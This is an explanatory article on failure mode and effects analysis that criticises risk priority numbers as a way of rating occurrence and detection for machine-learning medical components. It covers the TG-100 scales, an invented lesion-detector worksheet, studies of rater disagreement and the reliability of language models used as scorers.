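# Risk priority numbers and the difficulty of scoring occurrence and detection for machine-learning components

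## How a risk priority number is built

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a system might fail before it does. A team goes through the system part by part or step by step, lists the ways each can fail, and records the cause and consequence of each failure and any safeguards that could prevent harm. The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s, and it is now routine in car manufacturing, aviation, food production and hospitals.

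A list of possible failures soon grows longer than anyone can act on, so the team has to decide which to address first. The most familiar way to do this is with the risk priority number (RPN). The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how bad its effect is (severity, S), how often to expect it (occurrence, O) and how likely it is to slip past the checks (detection, D). It multiplies the three ratings to get a value between 1 and 1,000 and starts with the highest. The team bases the occurrence and detection ratings on experience with similar parts, earlier failures and what inspections tend to catch. For a part produced from data by machine learning, much of that experience is missing or misleading, so the two ratings become hard to defend.

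### A military procedure without a detection score

The US armed forces set out the procedure in 1949 in MIL-P-1629. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and the Society of Automotive Engineers published one for civil aviation in 1967. Ford introduced it to car making in the 1970s, after the controversy over the Pinto's safety, and an industry-wide standard for car makers followed in 1993.

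The military form had no detection factor. Its best-known version is MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Under it, a contractor put each failure into one of four severity categories, from I (catastrophic: a death, or the loss of the aircraft, tank or ship) down to IV (minor: an unscheduled repair). The contractor then estimated how probable the failure was. Without failure-rate data, that meant choosing one of five levels between "frequent" and "extremely unlikely". With data, it meant calculating a criticality number:

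C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the failure rate of the part, α the fraction of its failures that take the form in question, t the operating time, and β the probability that such a failure leads to the loss named in its severity category. Severity was a separate label outside the formula. The contractor described detection only in words, recording on the worksheet how an operator would notice the failure, such as by a warning light or a sensor, or that there was no way to notice it. The Department of Defense also excluded software from the standard.

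The RPN makes severity a factor in the product, replaces the failure rate with a rating from 1 to 10, and gives detection its own number. In 2019 a new joint handbook for the car industry replaced the RPN with a lookup table called action priority, but the RPN is still widely used elsewhere. A working group of the German Society of Medical Physics listed it among three common ways of ranking risks in *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*.

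### Filling in one row

A worksheet is a table with a row for each failure and cause. The *TG100 Implementation Guide* from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) gives an example for the step where clinic staff import a patient's images into the software that plans radiation treatment.

The team first states the step's function, which is to get the right images of the right patient into the planning software. A failure mode is a way the step can fail to do this, such as importing the wrong patient's images. The cause might be that someone selected the wrong patient by hand, and the effect is radiation in the wrong place or in the wrong pattern. Importing the wrong study of the right patient is a different failure mode, with two plausible causes, poor training and miscommunication within the team. These causes may occur at different frequencies, so each gets its own occurrence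 rating. They share a severity rating because the effect on the patient is the same.

Many worksheets then have a column for current controls: the tests, alarms and second looks that already exist. After that come the three ratings. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016), in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, define them as follows:

- O is the likelihood that a particular cause of the failure mode exists.
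- S is the severity of the effect on the final outcome if nobody detects or corrects the failure.
- D is the likelihood that nobody will detect the failure in time to prevent harm.

D runs against ordinary usage, since a high detection rating means that detection is poor.

When filling in the controls column, a team must choose whether to count existing checks, and this choice can change D a great deal. Huq and colleagues rated every failure as if no specific quality checks were in place, even where the clinic had plenty, because they wanted to design a programme of checks from the ground up and existing ones might be misplaced or useless. A team that wants to know how safe its current system is will instead rate it with existing controls in place. Both approaches are legitimate, but the resulting scores are not comparable.

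Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) studied the checks that proton therapy clinics make on each patient's treatment plan before or during delivery, in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (PTCOG is the Particle Therapy Co-Operative Group). Experts from five centres rated 44 failure modes, first without any such checks and then under each of three checking methods. The summed RPN fell by 40.3% with checks based on the machine's log files, by 34.7% with physical measurements and by 8.5% with an independent recalculation of the dose. According to the report, these figures come from expert scores and are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk.

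The last column is for action. The RPN formula doesn't set the value at which a team must act, so teams choose their own thresholds. *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams* describes a radiotherapy system whose developers treated any failure with an RPN above 125 or a severity above 5 as high risk. Huq and colleagues advise sorting the worksheet twice, once by RPN and once by severity. They marked roughly the top fifth to quarter of the steps by RPN, and used a severity of 8 as a separate cut-off. They also rank remedies, with physical interlocks that make the error impossible at the top and training at the bottom, because even well-trained people make mistakes. Once the action is in place, the team can rate the row again.

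### What the digits stand for

A rating means something only if the team has agreed what each number refers to. Huq and colleagues tied O and D to percentages in what is known as the TG-100 scale, which Emert and colleagues reproduced ten years later for their own ratings.

| Rating | O: how often the failure occurs (%) | D: chance that it goes undetected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
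| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | <0.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | <0.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | <1 | 10 |
| 8 | <2 | 15 |
| 9 | <5 | 20 |
| 10 | >5 | >20 |

The occurrence figures for ratings 5 to 9 are upper limits, so an O of 7 covers anything from 0.5% up to 1%. The detection figures are single values except in the last row. The steps between detection ratings are very uneven, which is one objection to multiplying the ratings. Moving from a D of 1 to a D of 2 multiplies the chance of a missed failure by twenty, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by a third.

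The TG-100 scale rates severity with descriptions rather than percentages. A 1 means no effect, 2 and 3 mean inconvenience, and 4 means a suboptimal plan or treatment. Ratings of 5 to 8 cover wrong doses whose harm ranges from limited to potentially serious. A 9 means possible very serious harm, and a 10 means catastrophe. Huq and colleagues found that more specific descriptions made the scale harder to use.

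Other teams attach different meanings to the same digits. The hospital team in *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* defined an O of 7 as once a week, and a D of 4 as a 60 to 70% chance of catching the failure. On the TG-100 scale, a D of 4 means the checks catch 99 failures in 100. Two RPNs of 108 from different worksheets are therefore barely comparable unless both teams used the same table.

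### Design, process and use

O and D also change their meaning with the stage of a product's life that the team is studying.

A design FMEA covers a product that may not exist yet. Here, O is how often a weakness in the design will lead to failure in service, and D is the chance that calculations and prototype tests will miss that weakness before the design is released. A process FMEA covers the steps by which people make something or deliver a service. In this case, O is how often a step goes wrong, and D is the chance that a faulty item or a botched step gets past inspection. An in-use FMEA covers a system in operation, so O is the rate of failure under working conditions, and D is the chance that neither an alarm nor a person catches the failure before it does harm.

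For software that reads medical scans, a design team and a hospital would base the detection score, D, on very different questions. The design team would ask whether its test set could have exposed the weakness before release, and the hospital would ask whether the doctor on duty will notice the error on this patient's scan. Good tests before release do not make the doctor more alert, so a low D on the developer's worksheet does not justify a low D on the hospital's.

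One advantage of systems in use is that they can leave records. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* uses 16,855 weekly test results, collected from 11 machines between 2014 and 2021, to score multileaf collimators, the sets of movable metal leaves that shape a radiation beam. It calculates the percentage of tests that failed and uses the matching O. Even with these records, D relied on expert judgement. Experts gave a monthly check a 4, and the paper subtracts two points because the weekly check ran four to five times as often. Huq and colleagues write that past experience may guide the choice of D, but that it will rest largely on expert opinion.

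### A worked example: the lesion detector

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that finds lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) on medical scans, developers collect many scans on which doctors have already marked the lesions. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model's marks agree closely with the doctors'. Because no line of code defines what a lesion looks like, a missed lesion may not trace back to a faulty line, as it would in a conventional program.

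The following example is invented. A hospital uses a model of this sort to flag lesions, and a radiologist then reviews each scan with the model's marks on it. The model's function is to mark the lesions and leave healthy tissue alone. The hospital's team carries out an in-use FMEA, counts the existing controls, takes O and D from the TG-100 table and expresses O as a share of all scans. Three rows of its worksheet look like this:

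| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Current control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lesion missed | Scanner type was rare in the training data | Disease goes untreated for longer | Radiologist's review | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| B | False alarm | Healthy tissue looks like a lesion to the model | Unnecessary follow-up tests | Radiologist's review | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 |
| C | Scan rejected | File-format fault | Delayed result | Error message on import | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

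The table converts these ratings back into rates per scan. In row A, the team expects this kind of miss on 5 scans in 10,000 and expects the radiologist to overlook 1 in 100 of those misses, which gives 5 undetected misses per million scans. In row B, false alarms occur on up to 100 scans in 10,000 and the radiologist wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of them, which gives at most 100 accepted false alarms per million scans. In row C, the format fault affects 2 scans in 10,000 and goes unnoticed 1 time in 500, which gives 0.4 unnoticed faults per million scans.

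The actions might be to add scans from the rare scanner type to the training data (row A), raise the score above which the model flags something as suspicious (row B), and check the file format before the scan leaves the scanner (row C).

A published worksheet for a similar system shows how much hangs on the controls. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied the TG-100 method to a hospital workflow in which a model might detect lesions on combined PET and CT scans. They treated the model as one more subsystem, with an input and an output, and considered three causes of a faulty prediction:

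- A hardware failure got O1, S5 and D1, for an RPN of 5.
- An input outside the range for which the model is valid got O2, S5 and D3, for an RPN of 30.
- A model that is not robust, so that small changes in the image can upset its output, got O3, S8 and D10, for an RPN of 240.

Mercolli and colleagues warn that the values are generic and not a reference for a real clinic. The D of 10 comes from a first pass that leaves out existing checks. They would lower it in a second pass because physicians review the output before anyone decides on treatment. Using the invented hospital's D of 4 instead would reduce the RPN from 240 to 96 without any change to the model.

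In the invented worksheet, the false alarm ranks first, with 112 points, and the missed lesion second, with 108, so a team that used only the RPN column would deal with the false alarms first. None of the three rows reaches the threshold of 125 that the ion-beam developers used, but the missed lesion would still get attention under their severity rule, or under the cut-off of 8 that Huq and colleagues chose.

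## Known flaws of the number: arithmetic and disagreement between raters

The false alarm has a higher risk priority number than the missed lesion, 112 to 108. That difference is meaningful only if the ratings can validly be multiplied and a second team would have chosen similar ones. Engineers have criticized the multiplication for more than two decades, and hospital researchers have tested the agreement between teams and found it poor.

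### Why the product has no fixed meaning

Numerical scales differ in how much arithmetic they support. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. An 8 is worse than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 need not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Fahrenheit, equal numerical steps represent equal differences, so addition and subtraction make sense. Ratios do not, because the zero is arbitrary. 80°F is twice 40°F numerically, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.7° and 4.4°, which differ by a factor of six. Multiplication and division require a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as weight and a count of missed lesions do.

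S, O and D ratings are ordinal, so relabelling a scale can change which failure modes have the highest product, even when the order of the ratings stays the same. The statistician Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, concluded that a product of three such ratings is "nonsense squared".

Changing the labels on an ordinal scale does not change the information it carries, as long as the order stays the same. If the hospital's team changes the severity label 9 to 9.5, the label still sits between 8 and 10, and the team's judgment of each failure is the same. But the score for row A, the missed lesion, rises from 108 to 114 and passes the 112 for row B, the false alarm. Any severity label above about 9.33 would have the same effect. Changing the occurrence label 3 to 3.2 would also put row A ahead, at 115.2.

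Some rankings stay the same when the scales are relabelled. The missed lesion has higher ratings than the rejected scan in row C on all three scales, so it ranks higher under any positive labels that keep the order. This doesn't hold for the missed lesion and the false alarm, because the missed lesion is worse on severity, the false alarm is worse on occurrence, and they tie on detection. To rank them, the team has to know how much extra frequency offsets a given reduction in harm, and ordinal ratings don't contain that information.

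### Putting rates and costs back in

The TG-100 scale does more than rank O and D, because it attaches a percentage to each score. Percentages have a true zero, so a team can meaningfully multiply them, but the RPN formula multiplies the scores instead.

Row A's scores correspond to 5 undetected misses per million scans. Row B's correspond to between 50 and 100 accepted false alarms per million, because an O of 7 covers a range of rates. The TG-100 scale describes severity only in words, so the costs here are assumptions: $100,000 for an undetected miss, including later treatment and the harm to the patient, and $1,000 for a round of unnecessary tests.

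| Row | RPN | Undetected failures per million scans | Assumed cost of each | Expected loss per million scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lesion missed | 108 | 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| B: false alarm | 112 | 50 to 100 | $1,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |

The RPN order doesn't survive. The missed lesion now accounts for at least five times as much loss as the false alarm.

An undetected miss should rank first if it costs more than 20 times as much as a false alarm, and the false alarm should rank first if the miss costs less than 10 times as much. Between those ratios, the order depends on where the false-alarm rate falls within its band. The RPN ranks the false alarm first in all of these cases.

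The near-tie between 108 and 112 comes from two errors that roughly cancel. In the product, the miss counts as 2.25 times (9/4) as bad as the false alarm, but the assumed costs make it 100 times as bad. The false alarm counts as about 2.3 times (7/3) as frequent as the miss, but the percentages make it 10 to 20 times as frequent. Correcting only the frequencies would have ranked the false alarm far above the miss, and correcting only the severities would have done the reverse.

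*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling and colleagues, 2019) contains a similar pair in its worksheet for the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that drafts radiotherapy plans. The ninth-ranked failure, scoring 240, is a badly placed point for calculating the dose (O10, S4, D6). The tenth, scoring 216, is a wrongly identified isocentre, the point in the body where the beams converge, when the markers on the patient's skin fall outside the scan (O3, S9, D8). On the TG-100 percentages, the misplaced calculation point gets through at least 2,500 times per million plans and the wrong isocentre 75 times. The published order is therefore right if a wrong isocentre is less than about 33 times as harmful as a misplaced calculation point. A severity of 9 on this scale means possible very serious harm and a 4 means a suboptimal plan,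 so the ratio could easily be higher.

### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, Bowles (2005) called the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Besides the misuse of ordinal numbers, the paper lists gaps in the scale, duplicate values and uneven sensitivity to small changes. Later critics have mostly repeated and illustrated this list.

Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but Wheeler counted only 120 different products, which leaves 88% of the range empty. No RPN can have a prime factor above 10, so every multiple of 11 is missing. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), summarizing Bowles's argument in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, note that the four lowest values take up 0.4% of the scale and the four highest take up 20%. The four highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. On the lesion worksheet, 112 is the smallest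 possible RPN above 108, despite the four-point difference, because no three ratings multiply to 109, 110 or 111.

Because the values bunch at the low end, a team can also misjudge how high a score is. An RPN of 360 is higher than 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, although it sounds moderate on a scale that runs to 1,000.

Ties are common. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of ratings. Fifteen combinations produce 360, and Wheeler interprets them using the rating tables in the car industry's FMEA manual. One of them (S10, O9, D4) is a hazardous failure that strikes without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of discovery during design. Another (S4, O9, D10) is a flaw in fit and finish that also affects about one vehicle in three and that design checks can't find. Ranking by RPN gives a team no reason to fix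 the first before the second. Ties also occur on shorter scales. One of Wheeler's clients used only the ratings 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations produced only 16 values.

The ties follow from giving the three factors equal weight. An inconvenience with S3, O4 and D9 scores 108, the same as the missed lesion. The product also doesn't rise in proportion to the quantities that the ratings represent. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, compare S, O and D ratings of 3, 4 and 5, with an RPN of 60, to ratings of 3, 5 and 5, with an RPN of 75. The second failure happens twice as often, but its RPN is only a quarter higher.

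The effect of a one-point change in a rating also depends on the other two ratings. If O and D are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 increases the RPN from 192 to 256. If O is 3 and D is 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 increases it from 192 to 216. On the lesion worksheet, one more point of severity adds 12 to the missed lesion's RPN, while one more point of occurrence adds 36. Under a threshold of 125, one more point on either O or D would move the missed lesion from "no action" to "action", with an RPN of 144 or 135 respectively. The same is true of the false alarm, with 128 or 140.

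Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, adds that the factors aren't independent. A deep scratch on a product is easier to see than a faint one, so severity affects detection. The quality of the checks affects how many failures anyone counts, so detection affects the occurrence estimate. The hospital has this problem too, because it learns about a missed lesion only if somebody finds it later, and weak checks make misses look rare.

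### Two teams in the same hospitals

Real teams often disagree by more than one point. The most direct test of this comes from two large teaching hospitals in one English National Health Service trust. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the full data.

Fourteen health professionals formed two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics given by drip. Too much of either drug can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing, so staff check the level in the blood. The teams had the same hospital policies, facilitators, ground rules, start and end points, and 10-point scales with written descriptions. None of them had taken part in an FMEA before. Each team met four times for 90 minutes and agreed its scores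 by discussion.

The teams drew similar maps of the process, one with 8 main steps and the other with 10. Each team then listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports the overlap as 17%, dividing those 17 by the combined total of 100. As a share of either team's own list, the overlap is 34%, so each team still missed most of the failures the other found.

None of the 17 shared failures got the same RPN from both teams. These are some of them:

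| Shared failure | RPN, team 1 | RPN, team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug goes to the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Patient has no cannula for the drip | 16 | 240 |
| Wrong dose on the prescription | 80 | 160 |
| No doctor writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not see the blood results | 168 | 280 |

Team 1's RPNs ranged from 12 to 168 and team 2's from 32 to 576. For the shared failures, team 2's total was nearly four times team 1's. The differences in severity, detection and RPN were statistically significant, and the difference in occurrence was just short of significance (p = 0.069). Leaving detection out of the product reduced the difference between the teams' overall totals but did not eliminate it.

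The two teams ranked the 17 shared failures differently, so team 2 had not simply scored everything higher. The rank correlation between their RPNs was about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The teams' top fives had no failure in common. Team 1's consisted of prescribing and monitoring failures, while three of team 2's concerned giving the drug. If action were required at an RPN of 168 or above, team 1 would have had 3 failures to fix and team 2 would have had 34. With a cut-off of 200, team 1 would have had none.

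Shebl suggests that the make-up of the teams explains part of the disagreement. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and gave laboratory analysis its own step. Team 2 had four pharmacists and put two pharmacy reviews on its map. But two teams are a small sample, and all the members were new to the method, so the study can't show how much training would reduce the disagreement.

### Scores against incident records

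When two teams disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' worksheets with the trust's database of reported incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 52 reports involving the two drugs, 22 met the study's criteria. The teams had foreseen the failures described in 13 of those. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of report, which neither team had listed.

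The teams' ratings also disagreed with the incident records. Staff who reported incidents had classed them all as causing no harm or minor harm, while most of the teams' severity scores for the same failures were between 5 and 7. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least monthly, whereas the staff who had reported such incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The one failure that a team scored 9 for occurrence, meaning every three or four days, was listed in the database as "rare".

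This last mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because incident databases miss most incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system caught about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patient records, and another in which spontaneous reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. The teams' estimates could therefore have been closer to the true rates than the database was. Severity scores may also differ because the reporters knew what had happened to the patient, whereas the teams were imagining what could happen and may have pictured the worst case. But under-reporting doesn't explain why fourteen professionals in eight meetings didn't think of omitted doses, which staff reported more than anything else.

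### One team, two scoring procedures

Even within a single team, the ranking depends on how the members combine their opinions. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had one hospital team score 30 possible failures in giving chemotherapy, using a healthcare version of the method. Members first scored the failures alone, and the researchers averaged their scores. The team also agreed on scores by discussion. The two procedures gave different scores for almost three-fifths of the failures, and for just over a third the difference was substantial. Discussion put almost twice as many failures above the cut-off as averaging did.

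A team that averages scores from several raters must also choose whether to average the RPNs or the ratings used to calculate them. Suppose two people rate the missed lesion and agree on a severity of 9. One gives O2 and D2, for an RPN of 36. The other gives O4 and D6, for an RPN of 216. The mean of the two RPNs is 126, just above a threshold of 125. If the team averages the ratings first, it gets O3 and D4, for an RPN of 108, which is below the threshold. Published studies use both methods. Averaging also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, because it involves addition.

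Individuals also use the scale differently. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, which covers whole-body radiotherapy, most participants used the full range from 1 to 10, but some ratings stayed between 1 and 4. Participants' highest RPNs ranged from 90 to 420. A threshold of 100 would therefore flag none of the failure modes scored by the rater whose highest RPN was 90.

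Discussion can hide such differences as well as settle them. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore et al., 2021), a British study of lung radiotherapy, two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers scored separately. The group then met to discuss the failures on which their ratings differed by more than 5 points, a generous tolerance on a 10-point scale. A difference of 4 points in the detection rating alone falls within that tolerance, yet it doubles the missed lesion's risk priority number from 108 to 216.

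Disagreement between sites can be larger still. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, including one of radiosurgery at three sites. With the same threshold of 99, one site classed 22 of its 135 failure modes as high risk, while another classed 110 of 146. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in safety. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing RPNs across sites, because the scales, working practices and scoring methods all vary.

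### Scores for systems that learn

FMEAs of learned components have these same problems because they use the same scales and the same kinds of team. Few of them measure disagreement between raters directly, but several show how unsettled the scores are.

Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2022), in *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk*, examined the same Radiation Planning Assistant that Kisling and colleagues had studied in 2019. It now included automated contouring, the outlining of the tumour and nearby organs on a scan. According to Hindmarsh and colleagues, the 2019 study listed 68 failure modes and classed 37 as high risk, and the 2022 study listed 290 and classed 21 as high risk. These counts are weak evidence of whether the tool became safer, because the two studies counted high-risk failures differently. Kisling and colleagues used a cut-off of 200 for the RPN or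 8 for severity. Nealon and colleagues used stricter cut-offs of 125 or 7, but then counted only failures specific to the tool.

A hospital in Würzburg provides better evidence, because its staff scored the risks of a system called Ethos before they had used it and again after a year. Ethos redraws the target and nearby organs on the day's scan and proposes a new treatment plan while the patient waits on the table. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) report in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* that staff logged 126 irregularities in that first year and that routine checks caught most of them. The most common, with 24 cases, was an inadequate outline of the target. Eight people from three professions then scored 111 failure modes.

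Only 7 of the new top 20 had been in the original top 20. Another 11 had moved up from lower ranks, and 2 were new. The failure that had ranked fourth fell to sixteenth, and one that had ranked nineteenth rose to seventh. Wegener and colleagues reasonably explain that some early fears had not materialized, new safeguards had brought their own risks, and planning problems had turned out more common than expected. They had also changed the rating scale and merged some failure modes between the two rounds, so not all the movement reflects experience. Still, a hospital that had focused on the original top 20 would have found most of the list out of date within a year or so.

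In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025) asked eight European centres to score one hypothetical workflow, in which software prepares the whole treatment and a person reviews it at the end. Automatic contouring and the final manual review were rated the riskiest steps. The centres gave the technical parts of the workflow low scores and worried more about whether people would recognise the software's errors. No such workflow was in routine use at these centres, so the scores reflect what experts expect to go wrong and could not yet be checked against events.

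### Language models as scorers

If people disagree this much, a team might use a language model to do the scoring instead. Tests of this on actual FMEA worksheets are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which models rate the severity or risk of other things.

Language models often rank risks in roughly the right order but score them too high or too low. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 items for harm and 50 for defence. A model's scores followed the experts' order fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.63 for harm and 0.78 for defence. But the model's scores were 18 points higher on harm and 24 points higher on defence, and the gap varied with the severity of the item, so the paper draws conclusions only from the order. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple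 Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models' ratings of cybersecurity scenarios rose and fell with those of human professionals but were lower overall. Shifts like these can move an RPN across a fixed threshold even when the order is right.

Models also disagree with each other. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compares two models that graded errors on a nine-level severity scale, across 60,568 records. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.29 or 0.37, depending on how heavily large differences were penalised. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the paper gives 0.6 as the usual target for high-stakes work. Part of the shortfall comes from the scale having so many levels, so ratings from 1 to 10 may have the same problem.

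On a medical worksheet, agreement also depends on the kind of judgement required. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) measures how far model judges agree about risks in medical answers, on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 for categories with tell-tale wording, such as a stated dose, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medication. The last two categories need clinical judgement, as does scoring the severity of a missed lesion.

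Using one model to score every worksheet would remove the differences between teams, but some randomness would remain. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assessed the same websites more than once, and its severity ratings varied more than its decisions about whether a flaw was there. Even consistent ratings can be wrong, as when a model always gives the missed lesion an O of 3 but the true rate is ten times higher than that score implies.

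The three experts in *FUSE* agreed closely, at 0.85 for harm and 0.91 for defence, where 1 is perfect agreement. They were rating finished texts, while an FMEA team rates events that mostly haven't happened, which probably explains much of the difference in agreement.

### What defenders of the number reply

Few defenders of the RPN insist that the multiplication is valid. They usually reply that it doesn't need to be, because the team only uses the number to decide what to discuss first. Hindmarsh and colleagues report that many of the studies they reviewed treat ranking as a qualitative comparison, so changing the ranking method doesn't weaken the analysis as a whole. Several readers made the same argument in online replies to Wheeler's article. One complained that people argue about scores without properly defining the failure, its cause and its controls, and that no scoring system will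 help without those definitions.

This answer works well for gaps and ties, because an agenda needs only a rough order, and a team that sees two failures at 360 can read the rows and decide which is worse. It works less well for disagreement between raters. Shebl's two teams would have opened their meetings with entirely different items, and a busy team may never reach item 20.

Defenders also point out that nobody is supposed to ignore a severe failure because its RPN is low. A commenter on Flaig's article wrote that any safety failure should get a severity of 10 and prompt action whatever the other two ratings are. Another of Wheeler's readers sorts failures into three severity classes and uses the RPN only within each class. Such a rule would separate Wheeler's pair at 360 and flag the missed lesion in row A. It is less common in practice than defenders imply. Of the 48 radiotherapy studies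 that defined a threshold for high risk, 16 had one for severity. The rule also doesn't help to rank the severe failures among themselves or the many failures of middling severity.

Christopher Vallee argued in the same exchange that ranking by severity alone can misdirect effort. Work at 1,000 feet is more dangerous than work at 10 feet, but if good controls make accidents at 1,000 feet rare and there are 60 incidents a month at 10 feet, the effort belongs at 10 feet. The same objection applies to Wheeler's proposed three-digit code, which sorts by severity before anything else. In the RPN, higher frequency can offset lower severity, though only crudely.

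The third defence is that the list is worth having even if the scores are not, and here the critics largely agree. Wheeler would still use FMEA at the design stage, when there are no data, because it is better than doing nothing. Shebl and colleagues found it useful for getting different professions to map a process together, but saw no need to turn possible failures into numbers. They also warn that a team can end up working to lower its RPNs instead of protecting patients. But Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by the same three researchers that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 staff hours, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. The list is also unreliable, since the two hospital teams had only 17 failures in common and both overlooked omitted doses.

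All three defences assume that teams use the number modestly, and many don't. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that set a numerical cut-off for the RPN, at values from below 100 to 300. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* analyses only failures with an RPN of 100 or more, using scores agreed by two physicists. It also advises other clinics to look at severity. Emert and colleagues went further by adding up RPNs and reporting a fall of 40.3%. A percentage reduction requires a ratio scale, so teams can't defend it by saying that the RPN only sets the order of a discussion.

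If a part has a long service record, two teams that disagree about its occurrence rating can settle the matter by looking up its failure rate. New technology often has no such record. In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) count this lack of failure history among FMEA's persistent limitations, because it makes even the list of failures and causes speculative.

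## Rating occurrence without a failure history

A mechanical part has a failure rate because it wears out. Bearings from one batch differ slightly in their flaws and in the loads they carry, so they fail at different times. A manufacturer can run a few hundred of them and count the failures per million hours. The λ in the US military's criticality formula is such a rate. Engineers can apply it to a new machine because the machine's bearings closely resemble the ones tested.

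It isn't obvious what an occurrence rating describes for a trained model. The model doesn't wear out, its parameters stop changing when training ends, and most models that read images always give the same output for the same input. If the invented hospital's model misses a lesion on a particular scan today, it will miss that lesion on the same scan tomorrow, and so will every copy at other hospitals. Running a second copy alongside the first would therefore add no protection.

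### Whether a model has a failure rate

The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been working on joint guidance for aircraft products that contain machine learning. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reported that aviation engineers involved in this work disagreed about whether a model has failure modes and failure rates at all. Engineers had already disagreed about the same question for conventional software.

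The argument against giving software a failure rate is that its faults are design faults, which are present from the first day or not at all and don't arise at random. Aviation practice therefore usually assigns software an assurance level instead of a probability of failure. The level determines how rigorously the developers must specify, review and test the program.

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts that machine-learning models have failure modes and failure rates. Commenting on the proposed version, Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither, but EASA kept both ideas in the issued version. Where a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA asks for performance measurements that give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. It acknowledges in a footnote that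 relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more work. For now, EASA will also reject applications that put machine learning in items at the two most critical assurance levels.

Software reliability theory has a reply to the case against a rate. The faults are fixed, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. The probability that a component fails on its next input is

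p = Σ q(x) × f(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x, q(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and f(x) is the probability that the component fails on x. If a model always gives the same answer to the same scan, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so all the randomness comes from q. f(x) can also take values between 0 and 1 when a language model picks its words partly by chance.

This reply works, but it makes the rate p a property of the model and the hospital together, because q in the formula describes the operating conditions, meaning the mix of inputs the component receives in use. A vendor therefore can't specify p for the model alone, and p changes if the mix of patients or scanners changes.

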